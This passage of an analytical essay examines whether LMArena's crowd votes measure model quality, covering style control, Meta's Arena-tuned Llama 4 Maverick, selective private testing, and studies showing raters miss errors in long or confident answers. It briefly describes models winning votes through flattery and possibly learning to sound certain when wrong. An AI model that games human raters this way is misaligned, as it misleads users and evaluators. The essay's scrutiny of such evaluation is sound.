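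These figures make it hard to argue that Arena's votes reward only presentation. By the same figures, well over a third of the average gain comes from other qualities of the text. That part isn't necessarily bias, because an answer that is easier to read is more useful to its reader.

The 61% estimate is only as reliable as the tests used to calculate it. An improvement that no test measures, such as clearer explanations from a newer model, counts as style. If developers have trained their models to do well on the tests, some of what counts as intelligence may be of little use to anyone. The estimate covers only English-language use. Caoui also adjusts the mix of prompts to match ChatGPT but relies on the preferences of Arena's voters, and ChatGPT's users might value the same answers differently.

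### Padding and explanation lose the same number of points

An answer can be long because it is repetitive or because the question needs a long explanation. Style control can't distinguish between these cases because it counts tokens without regard to their content. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right.

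Suppose that models X and Y both write answers one standard deviation longer than their opponents'. X uses the extra length to explain its reasoning, and voters choose it 62% of the time, which gives it an 85-point lead. Y pads its answers and wins half of its battles. With the 2024 coefficient, style control deducts 43 points from each model. X therefore loses about half of the lead it earned by explaining things well, and Y ends up 43 points behind its opponents even though voters liked them no better.

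LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. The vote log does not record which answers were correct, but experiments that plant errors in some answers can test directly whether presentation makes up for mistakes.

The same coefficient applies to every type of prompt on a leaderboard, although people seem to want different things for different tasks. Caoui found that bold text, tables and lists helped most when people sought information or practical guidance. More complex language helped with mathematics and coding but mostly hurt with practical guidance. A single coefficient for lists therefore deducts too little where voters like lists most and too much where they care less about them. Arena's temporary removal of style control from its search leaderboard is an example of this difficulty.

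Models can also please voters in ways that the four features don't measure. A developer could shorten a model's answers and add compliments and emoji, and ordinary style control would count any resulting votes toward the model's strength. Sentiment control covers some of this, but there will always be more features to add, and for each one someone has to decide whether voters were right to like it.

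### The same voters after the adjustment

Style control changes neither who votes nor how much each group's votes count. Its coefficients are averages over the people who happened to vote.

In another invented example, models A and B have equally good content, but A's answers are longer by one standard deviation. Group P casts 80% of the votes and likes length, which gives A a 55-point lead in that group. Group Q casts the other 20% and slightly prefers brevity, which puts A 5 points behind. The target population is half P and half Q. Averaging the points, which is accurate enough for small differences, gives the following results.

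| | Votes as cast | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead on the plain list | 43 points | 25 points |
| Estimated value of the extra length | 43 points | 25 points |
| A's lead with style control | 0 points | 0 points |

Without style control, the ranking overstates A's lead in the target population by 18 points, because people who like long answers cast a disproportionate share of the votes. With style control, A and B tie whatever the mix of voters. Style control can therefore remove one effect of an unrepresentative crowd, provided the groups differ only in how much they like length. This may help considerably, since Caoui finds that people's tastes on Arena differ mainly over style.

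But the style-controlled list estimates which model voters would prefer if the answers had the same style. People in the target population would prefer A by 25 points if they saw the answers as the models write them, and neither of Arena's lists would show that figure. Style control also doesn't correct for disagreements over content. If the software engineers on Showdown prefer the Claude 4.5 models for the quality of their code, a site with many engineers will rank those models higher with or without style control.

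LMArena presents style control as a way to show how preferences depend on style and formatting, and readers can use either the plain or the adjusted ranking, depending on their purpose. The plain ranking is better for someone who will use a chatbot with its default style. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who plans to specify the length of answers, or to a company that will format the text itself. If a model ranks far higher on the plain list than on the adjusted one, it probably got many of its votes because of presentation or long explanations, and a reader can look at a few of its answers to find out which.

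This defence works well for style but poorly for representativeness, because both lists come from the same votes. Also, most readers will see only the list Arena displays first.

### Models fitted to voters' taste

Developers can train models to satisfy the preferences that style control tries to remove, and they have a large incentive to do so. In April 2025, Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by Arena's scores.

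That month Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the model that had done so well on Arena, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves. It also added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to revise its policies.

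Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a similar account in a podcast interview that Willison quotes. He said the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

On November 22, 2026, the released version ranked 260th of 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. Much of its distance from the top is due to better models released since, so comparing it with older models is more informative. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before this version, ranked 252nd, and OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 ranked 236th.

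The two versions of Maverick are unusually good evidence that a developer can gain a lot on Arena by tuning a model for its voters. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of style, because Meta may have changed other things too. But style accounts for at least part of the gain, since the experimental version fell when Arena adjusted for formatting, tone and emoji together.

#### Private testing

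Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Maverick case was part of a wider problem. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that Arena had let a few large developers privately test many unreleased versions and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested as many as 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

If a developer tests many versions of a model and keeps the best score, the model looks stronger than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. With a margin of error of ±10 points on each score, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 10 points above its true score by luck. If the versions differ in style, the developer also learns which style Arena's voters like best and releases that version, which raises the score further than luck alone would.

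Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. They disclose that they began the study because they had noticed that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors.

#### Training on Arena's data

Developers also receive data from the battles their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

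To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model with different proportions of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, an automatic test that uses prompts from Arena and a language model as the judge. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the training mix and 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The paper's widely quoted gain of 112% comes from these two figures (49.9/23.5 = 2.12). The improvement would be about 200 points on Arena's scale.

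No people voted in this experiment, so the model might not have gained 200 points on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because large developers have private data that the researchers lacked. The ArenaHard result also doesn't show whether the model picked up a style that the judge rated highly or became better at the kinds of tasks that Arena's visitors bring.

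The paper describes such gains as overfitting, meaning that a model improves on the test without improving in general. Showing this would require evidence that the trained model did no better on prompts from outside Arena. If Arena's voters represent other users in their tastes and tasks, training on their votes improves the model for everyone. Otherwise, the training raises the model's rank and improves it for Arena's voters, but may make it worse for other users.

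#### Arena's response

Arena had begun to change its rules before the paper appeared. In December 2024, it published a testing policy that committed it to showing models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues believe their questions the previous month helped prompt the policy, but they report that differences persisted afterwards.

Arena says that since September 2025, a model that was on the site anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. The label warns readers that the developer may have selected the score from several. The new votes reduce the part of the score that was due to luck, but they don't remove an advantage from tuning the model to voters' taste, because they come from the same kind of voter.

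The researchers had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time for each developer. Arena's changelog up to late October 2026 includes neither a limit on the number of versions nor a requirement to publish their scores, although its separate leaderboard policy may cover them.

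## Experiments that set style against correctness

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes from the French site compar:IA, notes that Arena's regression could not settle whether style is a bias or a sign of quality. To separate the two, researchers need an experiment that changes one property of an answer and leaves the rest alone. For example, they can add false statements to a correct answer while keeping its length the same, or cut the answer in half while keeping it correct. If people then prefer the long false answer to the short correct one, accuracy can't be the reason.

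### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023) ran such an experiment in *Style Over Substance*, presented at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025. They chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out coding, mathematics and creative writing. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, and Wu and Aji edited them by hand where necessary. Six answers were about 100 words long. One was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, and two had the spelling or grammatical mistakes of someone learning English. The other six were of the same types but about 50 words long. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

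Pairing all the answers to each question, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji hired 377 crowd workers in the United States to judge them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They could choose either answer or a tie, but had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Another 20 people judged 200 of the comparisons. Wu and Aji call them experts because they all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but the degree did not have to be in the subject of the question, so "graduates" is more accurate. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 also judged answers.

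The table gives the resulting Elo ratings. All answers except the last are about 100 words long.

| Answer | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 | 1,415 | 1,265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors | 1,041 | 1,138 | 1,213 | 1,126 |
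| Grammatical errors | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |

Several major errors lowered a correct answer's rating from the crowd by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. These ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would score about 58% against a short correct one, counting each tie as half a win. The graduates penalized errors more than brevity, by 270 points to 133.

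In the abstract of the conference version, Wu and Aji state that answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The claim about length is true for the crowd, but the claim about grammar is doubtful. The crowd rated answers with grammatical errors only 10 points below those with several major factual errors, and rated answers with spelling errors above those with several major factual errors. Each of the crowd's ratings comes from 880 comparisons, so its margin of error is about ±23 points by the formula used earlier. The graduates clearly disliked major factual errors more than bad grammar.

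The graduates' ratings are much less precise because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The margin of error is about ±120 points for one rating and ±170 for the difference between two. Chance can't explain the size of their penalty for major errors, but it might explain their penalty for brevity.

Random clicking by crowd workers would have reduced all the gaps in the same proportion, so it can't explain why they penalized brevity more than false statements. Judging answers by length without reading them could explain it. Wu and Aji offer another reason the workers preferred longer answers, that the criteria they were given included level of detail. Arena doesn't give its voters that instruction.

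#### Asking about accuracy alone

Wu and Aji then asked the crowd and GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 considerably better at ranking answers by their factual errors, but helped the crowd little. On accuracy, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955. GPT-4's scores for the same two types differed by 412 points.

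Length also affected judgments of accuracy. Neither the long nor the short correct answers contained planted errors, yet the crowd rated the short ones 93 points lower on accuracy, and the graduates rated them 140 points lower. Raters who simply liked detail could have rewarded it under helpfulness, so some may instead have taken length as a sign that an answer was true, or counted missing detail as inaccuracy.

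### Confident wording

False statements may also be harder to notice in an answer that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions about tone. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and paid participants from Prolific marked the errors. The researchers also checked some answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

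| Hidden instruction on tone | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked the fewest errors in the confident answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. These counts exclude refusals, which were much more common when the model had to sound uncertain.

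The answers varied in length as well as tone. Hosking and colleagues note that the cautious ones tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The error rates the researchers found are also rough. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 for each of the five instructions in the experiment (two concerned the complexity of the language), and they knew what they were testing. The differences between 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the crowd's rates and the researchers' is much too large for that, though it may exaggerate how much individuals miss. If the team combined verdicts as in its first experiment, by taking the most common of four, an error that only one person caught did not count.

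Participants also gave higher overall scores to answers that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may tend to sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness itself raises scores. If it does, Arena's style control would not remove the advantage, because it doesn't measure tone.

### Errors in answers from a newer model

Both experiments used models from 2023, while *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote in August 2025. Its 24 participants worked in fields such as finance and healthcare and earned $70 an hour. Each judged 15 answers to problems based on the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Every answer consisted of step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers planted an error in the conclusion of seven answers but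 left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could find the mistake without looking anything up.

Participants only had to say whether each answer was correct. In the researchers' statistical model, their chance of judging correctly depended on the answer's length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct answers | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The researchers see a possible advantage for medium length, but the evidence is weak. The 15 answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and each came in only one length. With seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, a single difficult problem could produce most of the difference. The 95% confidence intervals for wrong answers overlap: 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long.

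The evaluators' low accuracy on wrong answers is better evidence. They were well-paid professionals whose only task was to judge correctness, but they accepted well over half of the wrong answers. However, the problems were hard, and a visitor to Arena would more easily notice a wrong date or a program that doesn't run.

### Taste and undetected error

Someone who votes for a well-written wrong answer may have noticed the mistake and still found the answer more useful, or they may have believed the answer. The two votes look the same in a log, but only the first voter would keep their preference after learning the facts.

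The ratings in Wu and Aji's main experiment could mean either that people missed errors or that they noticed them and preferred the longer answer anyway. When both answers were correct, the crowd's ratings imply a score of about 67% for the long one against the short one. When the long one had several major errors, this fell to 58%. If everyone who noticed the errors rejected the answer, and everyone else judged it as if it were correct, only 13% of the crowd need have noticed, since 0.87 × 67% is about 58%. But the score could also be 58% if everyone noticed the errors and most people still preferred the longer answer.

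Other results support the explanation that people don't notice errors. Wu and Aji's crowd barely distinguished correct short answers from badly wrong ones, even when asked only about accuracy. The participants in Friedman and colleagues' experiment had no reason to reward style. Hosking and colleagues also compared people who gave only an overall score with people who first checked the answers for errors. The second group's scores followed the errors more closely, so people do seem to care about mistakes when they are prompted to look for them. Some of the difference may come from people wanting their scores to agree with the errors they had just marked.

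Taste better explains some other preferences. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports a study in which readers compared human-written scientific texts with versions rewritten by a language model. On average, readers found the rewritten versions clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the original for a substantial portion of the texts. Readers who chose the clearer version made no mistake if the rewriting kept the meaning.

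Flattery is also easy to notice. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to flatter as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots designed not to. Someone who votes for a flattering answer may therefore notice the flattery and prefer it anyway, but they can still trust the accompanying advice too much.

#### More time and access to sources

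People may miss errors because checking takes effort, or they may simply prefer polished answers. More time and better tools should help only in the first case. The best test would randomly give some judges a search engine and plenty of time and give others neither, but the available evidence is less direct.

Hosking and colleagues told the participants who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed most of the errors that the researchers found. Being allowed to check evidently isn't enough when the pay rewards speed. Participants earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical participant spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

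A small test in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) also gave judges access to outside sources. For each of 50 factual questions, three people with graduate-level education compared the original answer with a version that the paper's software had corrected, and had to justify their choice. They preferred the original in 8 cases, typically because a simple question didn't need the extra detail. They credited the corrected answers with better structure and wider coverage as well as fixed errors, so the test doesn't isolate accuracy. It also had no group of judges without access to sources.

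Language models used as judges allow a cleaner comparison, because the same model can be tested with and without a search tool. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a fact-checking tool improved every automatic judge tested on long factual answers, and that judges with the tool identified the more accurate answer more often than human annotators did. The paper plausibly suggests that time limits and fatigue may make human annotators less accurate. But an automatic judge doesn't get bored or lose money by reading slowly, so its improvement shows only that checking facts helps the judges that do it.

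### From paid judges to Arena's voters

The judges in these experiments were paid to evaluate answers to other people's questions, while Arena's voters are unpaid and write their own prompts. Because of these differences, style could influence Arena's voters either less or more than it influenced the judges.

Arena visitors who know the answer will notice errors that a crowd worker would miss. Someone who tests models with a favourite riddle already has the solution, and a programmer can run the code. People with a real problem also have a reason to read carefully. Wrong answers should therefore lose more votes on Arena than in the experiments.

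Many people ask questions because they don't know the answers. Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could understand, but a visitor to Arena can ask about an unfamiliar disease or a foreign tax rule and have little chance of spotting a false statement. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk needed a record of accepted work and had to wait before submitting, and Hosking and colleagues included attention checks. An Arena voter who loses interest halfway through an answer has less reason than these participants to read on.

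People who write their own prompts may also want the model to agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared Arena's votes with two sets of paid judgments. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowd workers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. The second set was Community Alignment, the five-country dataset with answers that express different values. A language model graded how strongly each answer supported the user's claims. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more supportive than the other, minus the share in which it was less supportive.

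| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, Arena's voters favoured supportive answers slightly less than Anthropic's crowd workers did. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, supportive answers did much better with Arena's voters than with either paid group. This fits the idea that people enjoy being told they are right more than they enjoy reading that someone else is.

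This comparison is observational. The three groups judged different prompts, and the two answers on Arena usually came from different models, so the more supportive answer may have been better in other ways. The category of mistaken moral claims could also be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons. With just over 100, the margin of error would be about ±13 points.

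Few answers from current models contain several major mistakes in 100 words, so errors probably determine the outcome of a smaller share of leaderboard battles than of comparisons in Wu and Aji's experiment. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. The effect of length may not carry over either, because doubling an answer from 50 to 100 words may add useful detail, but doubling one from 500 to 1,000 words may only make it tedious.

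Even rare errors can affect the ranking, as an invented example shows. Models A and B write equally pleasant answers, but A makes a serious error in 5% of its answers and B in 10%. Only B's answer is wrong in 9.5% of battles, and only A's is wrong in 4.5%. If voters notice every error and always vote against it, A wins 52.5% of battles and leads by 17 points, a difference of several places near the top of Arena's list. If they notice only 13% of errors and otherwise choose at random, A's lead shrinks to about 2 points.

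Recruiting more representative voters would not restore those 15 points if the new voters missed the same errors. A panel matched to the census can correct for a crowd's unusual tastes, such as a liking for long answers that most adults don't share. Catching the errors requires voters who know the subject or have the time and tools to check. Such voters may be less typical of the population than the people they replace, but their votes could be closer to what the population would choose if it knew which answers were wrong.

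The distinction between style and correctness also matters to developers, because they train models on preference data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that making less than 1% of the training data favour a format was enough to bias a reward model, a system that learns from people's choices to score new answers. If training on votes can pass on a preference for confident wording in the same way, a model could learn to sound certain when it is wrong, even if no voter wanted that.

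## Crowd votes compared with expert judgments

Some studies compare the crowd with experts by giving trained judges the same answers that the crowd has already judged. Arena's Expert list uses the crowd's own votes but counts only those on expert-level prompts. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited researchers to vote on a separate platform for questions about scientific literature. Judging the same answers again is the cleanest comparison because only the judge changes. Arena's Expert list and SciArena also change the questions, so a different ranking may come from the questions rather than the voters' expertise.

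### Graduate students check Arena's votes

In their 2024 paper on Arena, Chiang and colleagues checked a sample of votes. They drew random battles between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's much smaller Llama-2-13B, and between GPT-4-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. They report 160 battles, apparently for each pair of models, since 83.1% corresponds to a whole number of battles out of 160 (133) but not out of 80.

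Two judges assessed the battles blind. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine or other outside sources, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle. Both were graduate students at Berkeley. Chiang and colleagues call them experts, but the paper doesn't mention matching their fields of study to the prompts.

| Judges compared | Llama-2-13B battles: agreement | By chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo battles: agreement | By chance |
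|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first student | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and second student | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| First and second student | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The students' agreement with each other sets a ceiling for the crowd, which can't be expected to match a careful judge more often than another careful judge does. Averaged over both pairs of models, the students agreed with each other 85% of the time and with the crowd 77% of the time. The gap was about 14 points for the Llama battles and 1 point for the GPT-3.5 battles. Each rate has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, so the average gap is more reliable than the gap for either pair.

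Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and most of the disagreement between the students to prompts with no single right answer. In one battle, a visitor pasted in a multiple-choice question about plant biology. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama gave the same option and explained it. Either response could be better, depending on whether the visitor wanted just the answer or an explanation too.

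The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality, but the test was an easy one because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. If two judges choose it in shares p and q of the battles, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree on

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of them. The crowd chose GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the Llama battles and the first student did so in 89.4%, which gives 75% agreement by chance. Their actual agreement was slightly lower. Someone who picked GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading would have matched the students in 83% to 89% of battles, more often than the crowd did. These calculations assume that the percentages count only outright wins. If they count ties as half a win, chance agreement would be lower.

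The shares themselves are more informative. Every judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but the students preferred it more strongly.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% (255 points) | 89.4% (370) | 86.9% (328) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% (203 points) | 82.5% (269) | 89.4% (370) |

The crowd therefore ranked the models in the same order as the students did, but with gaps about 65 to 170 points smaller on Arena's scale. The models were far enough apart that the smaller gaps did not change their order. The test included no closely matched models, such as those now in the top ten, where an overlooked error could more easily change which model ranks first.

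The crowd has also changed. In the same paper, Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", who might not differ much from Berkeley graduate students. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with Arena's current, much larger user base.

### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Surge AI, which sells expert annotation and other human-made training data to AI developers, gives a much harsher estimate. In a blog post attacking the leaderboard, it says it analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

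The post describes two of the votes. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the losing answer correctly explained the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other vote, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

These examples show that Arena's voters sometimes reward errors, but readers can't check how typical the examples are. Surge AI doesn't say who reviewed the votes, how it chose them, whether the reviewers could see the original verdict, or how it counted ties. It also doesn't report how often two of its own reviewers agreed, so readers can't tell how much agreement to expect when they interpret the 52%. Nor does it give a measurement to support its claim that voters spend two seconds on an answer.

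The 52% disagreement rate is hard to judge without the missing details. If the reviewers had to pick a winner and the sample contained only votes with a winner, random votes would produce 50% disagreement, so Arena's votes would be no better than chance at predicting the reviewers' preferences. That is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley results. If the reviewers could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", many of the disagreements may be milder, such as when a voter slightly preferred one answer and the reviewer thought the two were equal.

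Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* places Surge in the same market for human data as Scale AI and Prolific, and developers who distrust free votes might pay Surge for judgments instead. An independent team could check the figure by running a similar review on the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, with two people judging each battle, and publishing the reviewers' verdicts.

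Surge's post led to an argument about why voters miss errors. In the forum thread *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, one commenter wrote that the average person is no longer smart enough to give AI developers useful feedback. Another replied that unpaid people don't care to read closely. The Berkeley test fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, because the students had a search engine and several minutes for each battle, but not necessarily any training in the subject. The judgments described as expert in the paper may largely reflect care rather than expertise. A fair test of expertise would give untrained people the same time and tools.

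### Arena's list for expert-level prompts

The language model DeepSeek-V3 selects the prompts for the Expert list, according to LMArena's announcement of the list, *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. It classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field. In November 2025, 5.5% of prompts qualified. That share may have risen since May 2026, when Arena began taking harder prompts from ordinary chats.

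Arena's older Hard category is much broader than its Expert category. A prompt qualifies as Hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and technical accuracy, and about a third of all prompts do. Roughly 70% of Expert prompts are also Hard. Most of the remaining Expert prompts are advanced but not technical, such as a request to analyse the communication failures behind a railway incident. A question about removing algae from an aquarium was classified as Hard but not Expert.

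A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each prompt to any number of 23 occupational fields, which LMArena adapted from the US government's classification of occupations. Software is the largest field both overall and among Expert prompts. Mathematics ranks second among Expert prompts, higher than it does overall. LMArena acknowledges that its automatic labels are less strict and noisier than labels from human experts would be.

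#### How the ranks change

With the announcement, LMArena published a ranking for Expert prompts and another that weighted the eight largest occupational fields equally. This keeps software and writing from dominating the result, although no population splits its questions evenly across these fields.

| Model | Rank, eight fields weighted equally | Rank, Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
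| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6 | 28 |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 7 | below 30 |

Some of these moves could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1,501 ± 26 on Expert prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,465 ± 12, so the 36-point difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about ±29. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall of the two GPT-4 models. In data from December 2025, LMArena found the same pattern for GPT-4o and for models in general. Thinking models gained a median of 15 points on Expert prompts, while models that answer straight away lost a median of 9.

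Claude Opus 4.5, a non-thinking model, gained the most on Expert prompts. It was 5 points behind xAI's Grok 4.1 on the general list but 105 points ahead on Expert prompts. That raises its expected win rate against Grok 4.1 from 49% to 65%, a much bigger change than any of the age differences in Prolific's panel would produce.

All of this could be because some models are better at difficult questions. If Opus solves hard problems more reliably than Grok, it will win more battles on them even when the same people vote. The Expert list is therefore useful to someone with hard questions, but it doesn't show that experts and other people disagree about the same answers.

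The leaderboard scores provide some evidence that the people voting on hard prompts aren't guessing. The scores of the top 30 models span 84 points on Expert prompts. In random samples with as many votes as the Expert set, the span averages 66 points for hard prompts and 56 for all prompts. If voters couldn't judge the answers and chose at random, the scores would be closer together. The wide span means that voters responded consistently to some difference between the answers, though not necessarily to correctness.

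LMArena also compares its Expert list with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work that relies on expert annotations. Five models appear in both with roughly the same settings, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. For the same models, the list with eight equally weighted fields has a correlation of 0.6 with GDPval, if ChatGPT-4o counts as GPT-4o. The Expert list seems closer to what professionals prefer, but five models are very few, and one or two swaps account for the whole difference.

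#### A hard question doesn't prove an expert voter

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so a sophisticated question is some evidence of a knowledgeable voter, but the label depends only on the prompt's text. One of LMArena's examples asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. A professor might ask this, but so might a student who has just seen the theorem in a lecture, or someone testing models with a problem they found online.

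Scale AI knows its users' occupations, so its data can be used to show how well a question's difficulty indicates the asker's expertise. According to Scale Labs, professionals in every field ask harder questions about their own subject than other people do. Highly difficult questions made up 61.2% of those that medical professionals asked about medicine and 50.7% of those that legal professionals asked about law. The difference between experts and others was smaller in software, the largest field among Arena's Expert prompts, so difficulty is a weaker sign of expertise there than in medicine or law.

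Even in medicine, most hard questions could come from people without medical training. Suppose clinicians ask 10% of medical questions, and 60% of their questions are hard, compared with 10% of everyone else's. Of every 1,000 questions, clinicians would ask 60 hard ones and others would ask 90, so clinicians would cast only 40% of the votes on hard questions. The Expert list's filter would also discard the 40% of clinicians' votes that were on easier questions, although experts can spot wrong answers to those too.

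### SciArena and its researchers

SciArena recruited its voters for their expertise. Zhao and colleagues began with 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI tools to work with scientific literature, and each received an hour of training.

On SciArena, a voter asks a question about research, such as why large RNA molecules for use in medicine are difficult to characterize. Software searches a large collection of papers and gives the 30 most relevant passages to two unnamed models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the voter chooses between them as on Arena. SciArena instructs the models to avoid Markdown, and another language model makes the formatting consistent before the voter sees the answers. This removes much of the difference in style before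 the vote, whereas Arena adjusts for it afterwards.

The site is now open to the public. Later voters have to pass a check for abnormal voting patterns, which doesn't establish that they are researchers. Zhao and colleagues give 20,832 as both the number of votes from the first phase and the total behind the January 2026 leaderboard, so it is unclear how many votes came from people whose publications they had verified. If the 102 researchers cast them all, they averaged 204 votes each.

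#### How far the researchers agreed

A second researcher from a closely related field rejudged 400 of the battles, 100 from each discipline, and agreed with the first in 82% of them. Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. The overall rate is within the range found for the Berkeley students, although SciArena's models were closer in strength, which should make agreement harder.

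Zhao and colleagues also asked researchers to repeat some of their judgments after at least two weeks, and the researchers gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Two different researchers agreed with each other 12 percentage points less often. Careless or wavering votes would lower both rates about equally, so most of the disagreement between researchers probably reflects lasting differences in what they want from an answer. Some researchers may have remembered their earlier choices, which would exaggerate the gap.

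Three members of the team reviewed the public's votes in 150 battles, 50 each. They couldn't judge 17 because the subjects were unfamiliar. Of the other 133 votes, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

The 9% is far below Surge's 52%, but the two figures measure different things. Zhao and colleagues looked at votes and decided whether they were defensible, while Surge counted the votes it disagreed with. A reviewer can accept a vote as reasonable and still prefer the other answer. SciArena's public voters also probably know more about research than Arena's. The 17 battles the reviewers had to skip illustrate a practical problem for any expert leaderboard, since a researcher is an expert in only a small part of science.

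#### Detail, presentation and citations

Researchers also liked longer answers. The table compares SciArena with Search Arena, Arena's web-search section. A positive number means voters tended to prefer the answer with more of the feature.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.155 | 0.29 |
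| Citations that don't support the text | −0.154 | 0.27 |

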